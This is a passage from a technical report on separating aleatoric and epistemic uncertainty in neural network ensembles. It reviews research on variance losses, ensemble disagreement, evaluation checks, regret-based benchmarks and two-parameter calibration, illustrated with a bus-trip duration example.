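Ignoring points with a large variance is sensible if they are noisy, and some researchers count it as an advantage of the loss. But partway through training, the network cannot distinguish noisy points from difficult ones. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict how an object slides when pushed, and found that the points neglected in training were the most important ones, where the physical interaction was complicated.

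Their remedy, the β-weighted loss, multiplies each point's loss by σ²ᵝ, where the user chooses β between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a fixed weight, so the network can't lower its loss by changing it. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ²⁻²ᵝ. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and setting β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. In the example above, the ratio of 900 falls to 30 with β = 0.5 and to 1 with β = 1.

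β = 0.5 cut the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the sliding task, and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated robot arm. The gains were less dramatic on 12 standard regression datasets. β = 0.5 was statistically tied for most accurate on 7 of them, compared with 5 for the original loss and all 12 for plain squared error, which gives no variance. On a small yacht dataset, β = 0.5 had a larger average error than the original loss, though the results varied widely between runs. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, usually assigned higher probability to the test data than the β-weighted loss did, but their means were often less accurate.

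Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with β = 0.5. The β-weighted loss is useful only for training because its value no longer measures the quality of a model, so they recommend monitoring progress with the original loss. The weighting doesn't change what the variance output converges to. As Jiménez and colleagues point out, it helps the network find a better mean, but any remaining error in the mean still ends up in the variance.

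### Variances that are too small

A network that fits its training data too closely makes the opposite mistake and predicts too little variance. If it memorizes the durations of thirty night trips, its errors on those trips are close to zero, and the variance it predicts for them also shrinks toward zero. The loss then has no lower limit, because log σ² falls without bound as σ² approaches zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added a minimum variance of about 0.000001 for numerical stability, but this doesn't prevent overconfidence. They also noted that training with this loss might lead to overfitting and suggested adding a prior, a built-in preference for more plausible values.

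The effect appears even in a linear regression. With ten coefficients fitted to thirty trips, the average squared error on those trips is only two-thirds of the true noise variance. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sum of squared errors by 20 instead of 30, but no equally simple correction exists for a neural network. Seitzer and colleagues found that methods with a prior on the variance matched or outperformed theirs on some small datasets, which they attribute to less overfitting.

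The company can check for this problem using trips held out of training. For each trip, it divides the squared error by the predicted variance, and the average of these ratios should be near 1. An average of 3 means the variances are far too small. However, an average of 1 doesn't show that the variance output equals the true noise. For example, the network that predicted 34 minutes with a variance of 41 would pass this test.

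### Disagreement that counts twice

Averaging the members' variances can also overestimate the noise, even if the ensemble's mean is exactly right. *Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction* (*Journal of Cheminformatics*, 2023) explains that each member learns its variance around its own mean, but the ensemble predicts with the average of the means, which tends to be more accurate.

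Suppose trips average 30 minutes with a variance of 25, and five members predict means of 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34. If each member's predicted variance equals its own mean squared error, the variances are 41, 29, 25, 29 and 41, with an average of 33. The between-member variance is 8, so the total is 41. But trips vary around the ensemble's mean of 30 with a variance of only 25. The total is too high because the disagreement of 8 is counted twice, once in the members' variances and once as the between-member variance.

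This follows from a general identity. The members' average squared error in the mean equals the squared error of the ensemble's mean plus the between-member variance. Hence

average learned variance = true noise + squared error of the ensemble's mean + between-member variance

as long as each member's variance matches its errors. An ensemble with high epistemic uncertainty will therefore tend to report high aleatoric uncertainty too, which may be one reason why the two estimates move together.

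The paper removes the double count with a second round of training. The means stay fixed at the ensemble's average, and only the layers that output the variance are retrained around it. In the example, they would learn 25 instead of 33. The extra round doesn't remove any error that all the members share. If every mean were 4 minutes too high, the retrained variance would still include the extra 16.

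### What the spread across seeds contains

If the company had happened to record a different thirty night trips, its networks would make different predictions, even with the same seeds. Members that all train on one dataset can't show this variation. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, separate it from the randomness of training. They split the gap between a network's prediction and the best possible one into three parts:

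- *Procedural variability* comes from the random seed.
- *Data variability* comes from the accident of which examples were in the training set.
- *Model uncertainty*, as in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, comes from the limits of the chosen type of model.

Imagine repeating the whole project many times, with fresh data and fresh seeds. The variance of the ensemble's mean across these repetitions is

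variance of the average of M networks = data variance + procedural variance / M

If the data variance is 3 and the procedural variance is 5, a single network has a variance of 8, the average of five networks has a variance of 4, and the average of a hundred has 3.05. Adding more members cannot bring it below 3. Huang and colleagues later called some assumptions in this draft too restrictive and replaced it with a new paper in 2023, but the formula above assumes only that the seeds are independent.

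The between-member variance estimates how much one network's prediction depends on its seed. It doesn't include the data variance, and it doesn't shrink as averaging makes the ensemble's mean more stable. With division by M − 1, it averages 5 in this example whether the company trains five networks or a hundred.

Bias shared by all the members doesn't appear in any of these variances. Jiménez and colleagues argue that in flexible neural networks this bias comes more from finite data and regularization than from the limits of the architecture. Regularization, which includes techniques such as stopping training early to keep a network from fitting noise, pulls every member in a similar direction. The members then agree more, which lowers the epistemic estimate, while the bias that regularization introduces raises the aleatoric estimate.

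### Comparing seeds with resampled data

How much a deep ensemble misses depends on the data variance. Jain and Bates (2025) measured this variance for classification in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, using the bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by randomly reweighting the original. They made ten reweighted versions of each dataset, then trained an ensemble of ten networks on each version and on the original data. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, they used four versions and ensembles of four networks to save computation.

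They then split the mutual information across all the bootstrap networks into a part due to seeds and a part due to resampling. The four tasks covered photographs, skin lesions and news articles. The table compares the parts using the slopes of lines fitted across the test examples. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ both parts |
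|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On these tasks, the seed part was always larger, and the ordinary deep ensemble captured most of it. The ensemble also ranked examples in nearly the same order as the seed part, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. This agreement matters when only the ranking is used, such as when picking which examples to label next.

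The resampling part is probably even smaller than the table suggests. Jain and Bates compare averages over only ten seeds, or four for ImageNet, and these averages differ a little by chance even when resampling has no effect. The same inflation affects members that output samples. Here it adds roughly 0.1 to the ratio for ten seeds and 0.25 for four, which would account for about half of the ImageNet figure.

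The bigger doubt is whether the bootstrap is a reliable standard for comparison. Jain and Bates prove that it gives the right answer as data become unlimited, but only if the model can represent the truth exactly and its parameters are identifiable. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. The bootstrap also resamples a single dataset, so it can't show what examples outside that dataset might have contained. Like the ensemble, it measures only variation between fitted models, so it misses any bias they share.

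### Retraining on fresh data

Jiménez and colleagues avoided the bootstrap by inventing a problem for which they could draw as many datasets as they liked. The input x lies between 0 and 1. For small x, the true curve oscillates rapidly and there is almost no noise. For large x, the curve is smooth, but the noise variance rises to 1. They drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each, which gave 200 networks whose spread includes both procedural and data variability. They compared this reference with a deep ensemble of 10 networks and a bootstrap ensemble whose members each trained on a 60% sample of the data.

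| Training examples | Reference variance | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the gap to data variability, which can't fully explain it. They also report that procedural variability makes up the larger part of the reference variance at almost every test point, so an ensemble that fully captured procedural variability should have scored above 0.02. Differences in training may account for some of the gap. The reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data, while the listed training lengths for the deep ensembles are 50, 250 and 500 passes. The ensemble's score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.011.

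The evidence about bias is clearer. Where the curve oscillates, the ensemble fit it poorly, its predicted variance rose to account for the errors, and its members disagreed little. With 100 examples, its predictions missed the true mean by 0.147 on average, and the square of that, about 0.022, is three times the ensemble's epistemic estimate. Increasing the data to 500 examples made the members agree more closely in this region, but the average error was still 0.100.

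A second experiment used 1.2 million New York taxi trips. Jiménez and colleagues couldn't draw fresh datasets from the real world, so they split the records into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each. The 500 networks' predictions of log duration had an average variance of 0.0129, of which training randomness accounted for 0.0096. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data had a variance of 0.0083, which is 86% of the variance from training randomness and 64% of the total. These shares are close to Jain and Bates's, although the two groups used different tasks, measures and methods. The deep ensemble missed about a third of the total variance here, which seems a better guide to realistic datasets than the five-sixths it missed on the invented curve.

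The taxi data provide less evidence about bias. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate was 0.1222, almost the same as the 0.1218 from networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. But those networks could share errors with the smaller ensemble, so the agreement doesn't show that either figure is the true noise.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. If only variance is counted, the bound holds for one network but not necessarily for the ensemble's average. With the taxi figures, Huang and colleagues' formula puts the variance of a five-network average at 0.0033 + 0.0096/5, or about 0.0052, which is less than the ensemble's reported variance of 0.0083. The reported variance therefore overstates how much the ensemble's mean depends on chance, but it can still understate the total epistemic uncertainty because it omits the bias.

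### Disagreement can vanish as networks grow

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes one way that larger networks can give worse uncertainty estimates than smaller ones. It starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. As the inner ensembles grow, their average predictions converge to the same value, so the disagreement between them approaches zero.

Suppose half of all networks give flu a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01. Two single networks may disagree completely, but two large groups of them will both average about 0.5, so the mutual information between the groups is close to zero. The networks within each group still disagree, but the formula counts that disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. Huang and colleagues' formula also predicts that the group averages will be close, since averaging M networks divides the procedural variance by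 M.

Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He treated them as 24 single members, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information fell on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. It also became modestly worse at separating these photographs from CIFAR-10 images.

Kirsch then proposes that a wide network works like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and increased their width up to 64-fold. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images. This reproduced a result from a 2024 preprint by Fellaji and Pennerath, who called it the "epistemic uncertainty hole". The wider ensembles in the digit experiment were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar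 images, whereas Fellaji and Pennerath, according to Kirsch, found that detection deteriorated significantly for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Disagreement between members can fall because the predictions of wide networks depend less on the seed. In that case, the between-member variance correctly measures a small procedural variance. It should not be treated as the whole of epistemic uncertainty, because the data variance and the shared bias can remain even when the members agree.

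Kirsch connects his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks. He argues that, in this theory, every seed leads to the same predictions under suitable conditions. These conditions matter because, in the formula that Huang and colleagues use for very wide networks, the trained prediction starts from the network's output before training. If that output differs between seeds, the trained predictions can still differ somewhat away from the training data.

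If averaging inside the network hides disagreement, some of that disagreement should be recoverable. Kirsch took one of the widest digit networks and learned ten masks, each switching off a different set of weights. The ten resulting sub-networks nearly recovered the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble, but the total entropy of their predictions was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network. Results with large pretrained image models were also mixed. Kirsch says the experiments fit his hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations.

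### Choosing the members

Five members are a reasonable default for the mean prediction. By Huang and colleagues' formula, averaging five members removes 80% of the procedural variance, and averaging ten removes 90%. Ten are easier to justify if the company needs the between-member variance itself, because an estimate of it from five networks is very imprecise.

More data can reduce both the procedural and data parts of the uncertainty, while more ensemble members reduce only the procedural part. In Jiménez and colleagues' invented problem, going from 100 to 500 examples cut the reference variance by about two-thirds, and both parts fell. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data, but their comparison doesn't establish that. A better argument for extra members is that they are usually cheaper than extra data.

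Training each member on a bootstrap sample is meant to add the missing data variance, but an ordinary bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse. In Jiménez and colleagues' experiments, it didn't widen the spread, which on the taxi data was 0.0082 for the bootstrap ensemble and 0.0083 for the ordinary one. Jain and Bates's random weights keep every example in training, but separating the two sources of variance their way takes about a hundred networks instead of ten. With a very large dataset, a company can train members on separate subsets, as in the taxi experiment. The spread then comes from networks trained on less data, so it overstates the variation of networks trained on everything.

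Members with different architectures can disagree where members of one type would all make the same error. If one network smooths over the rush hour and another follows it closely, the difference between their predictions increases the between-member variance. But the spread then depends on which architectures the company chose, and a poor one raises the epistemic estimate without providing any information about the data. Even networks with different architectures can share an error if they are trained on the same records. If the drivers start the clock two minutes late on every trip, every architecture will learn durations that are two minutes too short.

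## Testing whether the separation worked

The bus company can test the separation by changing the training data in a way that should affect only one of the two terms, retraining the ensemble, and checking whether the estimates change as expected. It needs this indirect test because it can't look up a trip's true epistemic uncertainty. Where it has several outcomes for the same input, it can also compare the within-member term with the spread of those outcomes.

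| Check | Within-member term | Between-member term |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to the training labels | rises by the amount added | stays about the same |
| Add training data of the same kind | stays about the same | shrinks |
| Remove the training data from one region | no firm expectation there | rises in that region |
| Compare with repeated labels | matches their spread | not tested |

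When the company adds noise or data, it needs to check both columns. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that total uncertainty rises both when labels get noisier and when data get scarcer. A test that only checks whether each estimate responds to its own cause could therefore be passed by using total uncertainty for both estimates. Each estimate must also stay the same when the other's cause changes, a property they call orthogonality.

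### Adding noise to the labels

Suppose the company adds a random error with a variance of 16 to every recorded duration and retrains its ensemble. If the within-member variance was 9 before, it should now be about 25. If it rises only to 19, the members are probably fitting some of the noise.

With class labels, an experimenter can also check the size of the rise. Suppose they replace 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with classes picked at random from all ten. An unambiguous image then has its original label with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability 0.02. The entropy of those probabilities is 0.87 nats, so the members' average entropy on such images should be close to that.

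de Jong and colleagues shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of 10%. They used two image collections, a small table of wines and a set of brain recordings, with several kinds of model, including deep ensembles of ten networks. On photographs from CIFAR-10, the entropy split did fairly well: the aleatoric estimate rose with the noise while the epistemic one stayed roughly level. An alternative split, in which each network predicts a mean and a variance for its logits, failed the check because both estimates rose together.

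When all the labels were random, the epistemic estimate from the entropy split fell, partly because total entropy has a maximum. With ten classes it can't exceed 2.30 nats, so as the members' average entropy approaches that limit, the mutual information (the epistemic estimate) must approach zero, however high the actual epistemic uncertainty is. A label-noise test is therefore safer if it randomizes well under 100% of the labels.

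A small rise in the epistemic estimate (the between-member term) can be correct when label noise increases, because noisier labels carry less information. If the company estimates a route's average duration from 100 trips, the variance of that estimate is σ²/100, where σ² is the noise variance. Raising σ² from 9 to 25 raises the variance of the estimate from 0.09 to 0.25.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes a ratio for judging the rise: the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate divided by the percentage increase in the aleatoric one. Zero means perfect separation, 1 means the two move together, and anything above 0.3 counts as substantial contamination. The ratio can understate contamination when the data start out clean. If noise raises the average entropy from 0.02 to 0.87 nats, an increase of more than 4,000%, the epistemic estimate could triple and the ratio would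 still be only about 0.05.

The noise also has to be added to the labels rather than the inputs. Blurring or shrinking photographs removes information about the class, but it also produces images unlike those in the training set, so both kinds of uncertainty may rise. De Jong and colleagues make this objection to some earlier experiments by Wimmer and colleagues.

### Adding data

For the opposite check, de Jong and colleagues trained on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each dataset. Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty, so they used the change in accuracy as a stand-in. The epistemic estimates from deep ensembles with the entropy split had a correlation above 0.95 with that change.

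The aleatoric estimate should have stayed level, since adding photographs doesn't make each one more ambiguous. Instead it usually rose with the amount of data, for every kind of model on CIFAR-10. The entropy split's aleatoric estimates correlated with the epistemic stand-in at about 0.6 in magnitude. The pattern was the same for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on the much larger ImageNet collection. Its epistemic estimate did well on both criteria, but its aleatoric estimate still changed with the amount of data.

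Wimmer and colleagues had found that the aleatoric estimate fell as data were added in three of four cases. Training length may explain the disagreement. de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when they had less data, because a classifier that sees few examples only a few times underfits and gives vague probabilities that look like noise. Too many passes, though, make the network memorize the examples and become overconfident. The company should train each version until its error on held-out trips stops improving, rather than fix the number of passes. If the within-member term is still changing at the full dataset size, the estimate hasn't settled.

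A falling between-member term is encouraging but says little about single predictions. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) measured the true regret of image classifiers trained on increasing numbers of CIFAR-10 labels, using a test set that many people had labelled. The average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images with a different recipe had a lower regret, 0.34, but its epistemic estimate ranked the images by regret less accurately than the 10,000-label network's estimate did.

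### Removing data from a region

The company can retrain the ensemble without any trips after midnight, then predict those trips. Compared with the ensemble trained on all trips, the between-member variance should rise at night and barely change by day. Comparing night with day in a single ensemble isn't enough, because the members' predictions may differ more at night even when the training data includes night trips.

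The training data don't constrain the within-member term in the gap, so a change there is hard to interpret. Low between-member variance isn't always wrong either. If night traffic follows the same pattern as quiet Sunday mornings, the members may agree because they can all predict night trips well. Errors on the withheld trips show whether that agreement is justified. The ensemble fails the test if its errors grow at night but its disagreement doesn't.

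Researchers more often skip the retraining and test an ensemble on a different collection of inputs, where disagreement tends to be higher. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement rises by more than would be expected from the uncertainty of single networks. They measured a network's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. The ensemble's total uncertainty is then its members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their probabilities, which is the same variance split for labels as before.

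Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted test sets included new photographs of the same classes from other sources and copies of the original photographs with added blur or fog. The variance between members' predictions was higher on the shifted images. But when they compared familiar and shifted images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same, with differences that were either a few percentage points or statistically insignificant.

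Suppose the variance between members is 0.10 on hard images and 0.01 on easy ones, and that 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted images are hard. The average variance is then 0.019 on familiar images and 0.046 on shifted images. It more than doubles, even though members disagree no more about hard shifted images than about hard familiar ones. Someone who looks only at the averages would conclude that the between-member term detects unfamiliar images, when a single network's uncertainty would have revealed the same shift.

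This is a problem for the separation because ambiguity and unfamiliarity each raised both terms. However, the shifted collections contained the same classes as the training data, so the result doesn't show how ensembles react to classes absent from training. The experiments also covered only classification, where a network's probabilities determine its own uncertainty, whereas a network that predicts durations can vary its prediction and its uncertainty independently.

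Abe and colleagues also show that the disagreement measures how much ensembling improves the Brier score, which is the squared error of the class probabilities. The ensemble's score is better than its members' average score by exactly the variance between their predictions. The researchers compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of similar accuracy, and found that both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. They take this as a reason to doubt that ensembles offer anything unique. The result fits this report's definition of epistemic uncertainty, which includes error that a better model could remove.

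### Comparing with repeated labels

When several people label the same photograph, the spread of their answers gives a direct estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) used ImageNet photographs labelled this way to test 18 methods, comparing the best-performing uncertainty score from each with the entropy of the human labels. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all the methods.

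Even a perfect method would score below 1, because many photographs have exactly the same label entropy and their order is arbitrary. Nobody knows the highest possible score, but the methods still have a lot of room for improvement, and none was clearly better than the others.

Having too few labels per photograph makes people seem to disagree less than they do. For a photograph that people call "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, the true entropy is 0.693 nats, but the entropy of the collected labels averages only 0.58 with five labels and about 0.68 with fifty. If the company had only five labels per photograph, an ensemble that correctly reports 0.693 would seem to overestimate the noise.

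The people who supply the repeated labels also have to resemble those who supplied the training labels. A network trained on specialists' diagnoses learns how much specialists disagree, so its estimate would look too low if it were compared with students' diagnoses. Bus trips rarely repeat exactly, so the company has to group trips on the same route at nearly the same hour and in similar weather. The inputs still differ somewhat within each group, which makes the spread of outcomes slightly too large.

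*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) offers a way around the shortage of repeated labels for tabular data. Its 13 partly synthetic datasets, built from public ones, have known correct posteriors, so researchers can calculate the true uncertainties and compare a method's estimates with them.

### Does a high correlation mean failure?

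Correlating the two estimates across test inputs is a quick check that needs no retraining. Mucsányi and colleagues centred their benchmark of nineteen methods on this check. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, as an ensemble does, so the entropy split can be applied to them. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that none of the methods had separated the two uncertainties.

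They considered that the true uncertainties might also be correlated, since ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones and a model has less practice with them. To estimate this unavoidable correlation, they compared the entropy of the human labels with the models' epistemic estimates and got at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes.

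Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true components can be strongly correlated, and they measured the correlation on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They took the entropy of an image's labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret of a model's prediction as the true epistemic uncertainty. For the median method, the two had a rank correlation of 0.87.

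The reason is clearest in a network trained on one label per image, which tends to be confident about everything. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and everyone agrees that the image shows a cat, its regret is 0.01 nats. If people are evenly split between cat and dog, its regret is 1.61 nats. The network's regret is therefore highest on the ambiguous images. In each of eight smaller image collections, the correlation was lower when the networks trained on the full distribution of human labels instead.

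The reply succeeds on CIFAR-10. In Paplhám and colleagues' own experiments, the two estimates from a deep ensemble had a correlation of 0.77, lower than the 0.87 between the true components. It is unclear whether the reply succeeds on ImageNet, because the limit of 0.45 compares human labels with an *estimate* of epistemic uncertainty, and errors in that estimate could push the correlation either way. A true correlation of 0.87 can't be assumed for other data, since it ranged from −0.16 to 0.68 in the eight smaller collections.

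The correlation between the two estimates, whether high or low, is a poor test of whether the separation worked. An ensemble could return random numbers for one of the estimates and get a correlation of zero. The pair with a correlation of 0.15 also looks good partly because of tuning. The Mahalanobis method was best at detecting corrupted images at the severity it was trained on, but it lost that advantage at the next level of severity.

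### Scoring epistemic estimates by regret

Most evaluations of epistemic uncertainty use indirect tasks. In out-of-distribution detection, the estimate has to be higher for unfamiliar inputs. In active learning, the estimate determines which examples to label next, and the score is the retrained model's accuracy. Paplhám and colleagues' benchmark instead tests directly whether the estimate identifies the inputs with high regret.

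With repeated labels, the regret of each prediction is easy to compute. Under logarithmic loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the human label frequencies. The benchmark sorts the test images by a method's epistemic estimate, keeps the fraction with the lowest estimates, and averages their regret. It repeats this for every fraction from nearly none to all of the images and averages the results. It then rescales this average so that sorting by the true regret scores 0 and a random order scores 1.

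Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods this way on CIFAR-10H, eight image collections from the DCIC suite, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces whose ages many people had guessed. The table shows how closely the methods' ranking by regret matched their rankings on other tasks, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The last column compares two training runs with different seeds. The DCIC figures are medians that exclude three collections with unstable rankings.

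| Dataset | Out-of-distribution detection | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret, another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 (similar images), 0.04 (very different) | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| DCIC | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 (similar images), 0.47 (very different) | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, a method's rank in out-of-distribution detection was almost unrelated to its ability to find regret, with a correlation of 0.18. With only fourteen methods, a different selection could easily have made the correlation somewhat higher or lower. But the small agreement depends on NatPN, which came last on both tasks, and the correlation drops to −0.03 without it.

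Deep ensembles ranked first at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, second at detecting very different ones, and first in active learning. But they ranked eighth at finding regret under logarithmic loss, with a score of 0.478, about halfway between the ideal order and a random one.

Their within-member term, the average entropy of the members, was better at finding regret, with a score of 0.450. The difference was much larger when the loss was whether the predicted class was wrong, with scores of 0.072 for the within-member term and 0.347 for the between-member term. On CIFAR-10H, ambiguous images tend to have high regret, so a good estimate of ambiguity also helps find regret. These results therefore don't mean that the company should swap the two terms.

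The ranking by regret isn't a guide to which model to use, either. Evidential networks, single networks that output a distribution over class probabilities, came first with 0.153, but the rescaled score reflects only the quality of the order, not the amount of regret. Before rescaling, they had the worst score of the fourteen, at 0.81 nats compared with 0.14 for deep ensembles, and their accuracy was 90% compared with 96%.

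The result also depends on the choice of loss. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under logarithmic loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. The regret is zero if only the predicted class counts, because the model still chooses "cat". On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of the methods under any two of these losses had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44.

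Even a perfect estimate of regret may not do best on the indirect tasks. The best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the two collections and doesn't use the model's error. In active learning, the most useful label improves predictions on many other inputs, and it may not belong to the input with the highest regret. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by using the true regret to choose which inputs to label. On the DCIC collections, the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained with randomly chosen labels, or less accurate.

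Selective prediction, in which a model declines its most uncertain inputs to reduce its overall error, agreed most closely with the regret task, but the two can rank images differently. If people are evenly split on an image and the model also predicts 0.5, its expected loss is 0.69 nats and its regret is zero. If everyone says "cat" on another image and the model gives that label a probability of 0.55, its expected loss and regret are both 0.60. Selective prediction declines the first image before the second, while the regret task ranks the second as more uncertain. The tasks agree in practice because, on most of these datasets, images with a high expected loss also have a high regret.

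This similarity makes most of the datasets unsuitable for testing the separation, because a single number can order the images almost perfectly for both purposes. Expected loss and regret clearly differed on two DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. On these, Paplhám and colleagues measured the gap between each method's results and the best possible trade-offs between expected loss, regret and the number of images answered. A gap of 0 is optimal, and a gap of 1 matches a random order. They compared the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates with that method's best single score.

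For the median method, using both estimates reduced the gap by only 4% on Pig, to 0.40, and by 9% on Treeversity#6, to 0.28. Deep ensembles did somewhat better, with gaps of 0.36 and 0.23. These figures favour the combination, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images.

This is stronger evidence against current methods than the correlations, because it measures what the second estimate adds in cases where it could have helped. But it comes from only two collections, with one network architecture and three seeds, and the true distribution is approximated from human labels. The regret also includes every shortfall in a prediction, including biases that all the members share, so no measure of disagreement could detect all of it.

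### Calibrating the two terms together

If the checks suggest that one term is too large and the other too small, the company can rescale them without retraining. The usual correction for a classifier, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single temperature T, which moves the probabilities closer together if T is above 1 and further apart if T is below 1. A single T applied to the ensemble's averaged probabilities can't make the ensemble less certain where the members disagree and more certain where they agree.

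Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two settings instead. The first, c₁, is a temperature for each member's own prediction and mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the distances between the members' logits and their average, which mainly adjusts the epistemic part. If zₘ is the vector of logits from member m and z̄ is the average over the members, the new logits are

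new zₘ = [z̄ + c₂(zₘ − z̄)] / c₁

JUCAL converts these back to probabilities and then averages them. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, the ensemble stays as it was.

Suppose two ensemble members give one patient flu probabilities of 0.88 and 0.5, and both give a second patient 0.69. The average is 0.69 for each patient. Setting c₂ = 2 stretches the disagreement between members, which lowers the first patient's average to 0.61 but leaves the second's at 0.69 because the members agree. Setting c₁ = 2 instead lowers both averages, to 0.62 and 0.60.

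JUCAL chooses its two settings by trying a grid of values and keeping the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples that the members didn't train on. One label per example is enough. Heiss and colleagues reused the validation data they had used to select the members, and measured the results on a separate test set. The method needs only the members' outputs, and the search takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

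The main experiments used language models that other researchers had trained to classify text. They covered six tasks, each with a full training set and a version with 10% of the data. Ensembles of 5 or 50 models were built by repeatedly adding whichever model most improved the validation score. The ensembles mixed architectures, so their members varied more than networks that differ only in their random seeds.

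JUCAL reduced negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods, and average prediction set size by up to 20% at the same coverage. On most of the datasets, an ensemble of five models calibrated with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of fifty calibrated with ordinary temperature scaling, while using about a tenth of the compute per prediction. Heiss and colleagues also report gains on image classification, but they describe the work as preliminary and note that their calibration sets were rather large.

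Some of the benefit comes from correcting the members individually rather than from the second setting. Giving every member the same temperature before averaging, with no adjustment for disagreement, also produced smaller prediction sets and improved the ranking of uncertain examples.

The calibrated terms also passed one of the checks. When the training data grew from 10% to the full set, the epistemic estimate fell on all six tasks for the 50-model ensembles and on five for the 5-model ensembles. The aleatoric estimate did not fall systematically.

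Good calibration doesn't prove that the separation is correct, because the likelihood depends only on the averaged probabilities. Two pairs of settings can fit the calibration data about equally well but divide the uncertainty differently. The settings are also the same for every input, and the calibration data usually resemble the training data, so a value of c₂ that works on familiar inputs may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. If all the members make the same error and agree, their disagreement is zero, and multiplying it by c₂ still gives zero.

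## Why a random target calls for a wide prediction set

Suppose the bus company's ensemble has passed its checks, and for one trip the within-member variance is large while the members agree closely. The 90% prediction set for that trip will be wide. If the variation comes from chance, even someone who knew the exact probability of every duration would return a set just as wide. In that case the width doesn't mean the model has failed, though a manager might think so and prefer the app to show a dash.

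### The oracle set

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) describes an oracle that knows the true distribution of the target for every input. The oracle ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds them to the set in that order until their total probability reaches the required coverage. If four diagnoses have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the first two reach only 80%, so a 90% set must include the first three.

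No smaller set has enough coverage, because even the two most probable labels, which give the highest coverage of any two-label set, fall short. Swapping a less probable label in a set for a more probable one outside it raises the set's coverage without changing its size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same oracle set as the labels whose true probability reaches a threshold that can vary between inputs.

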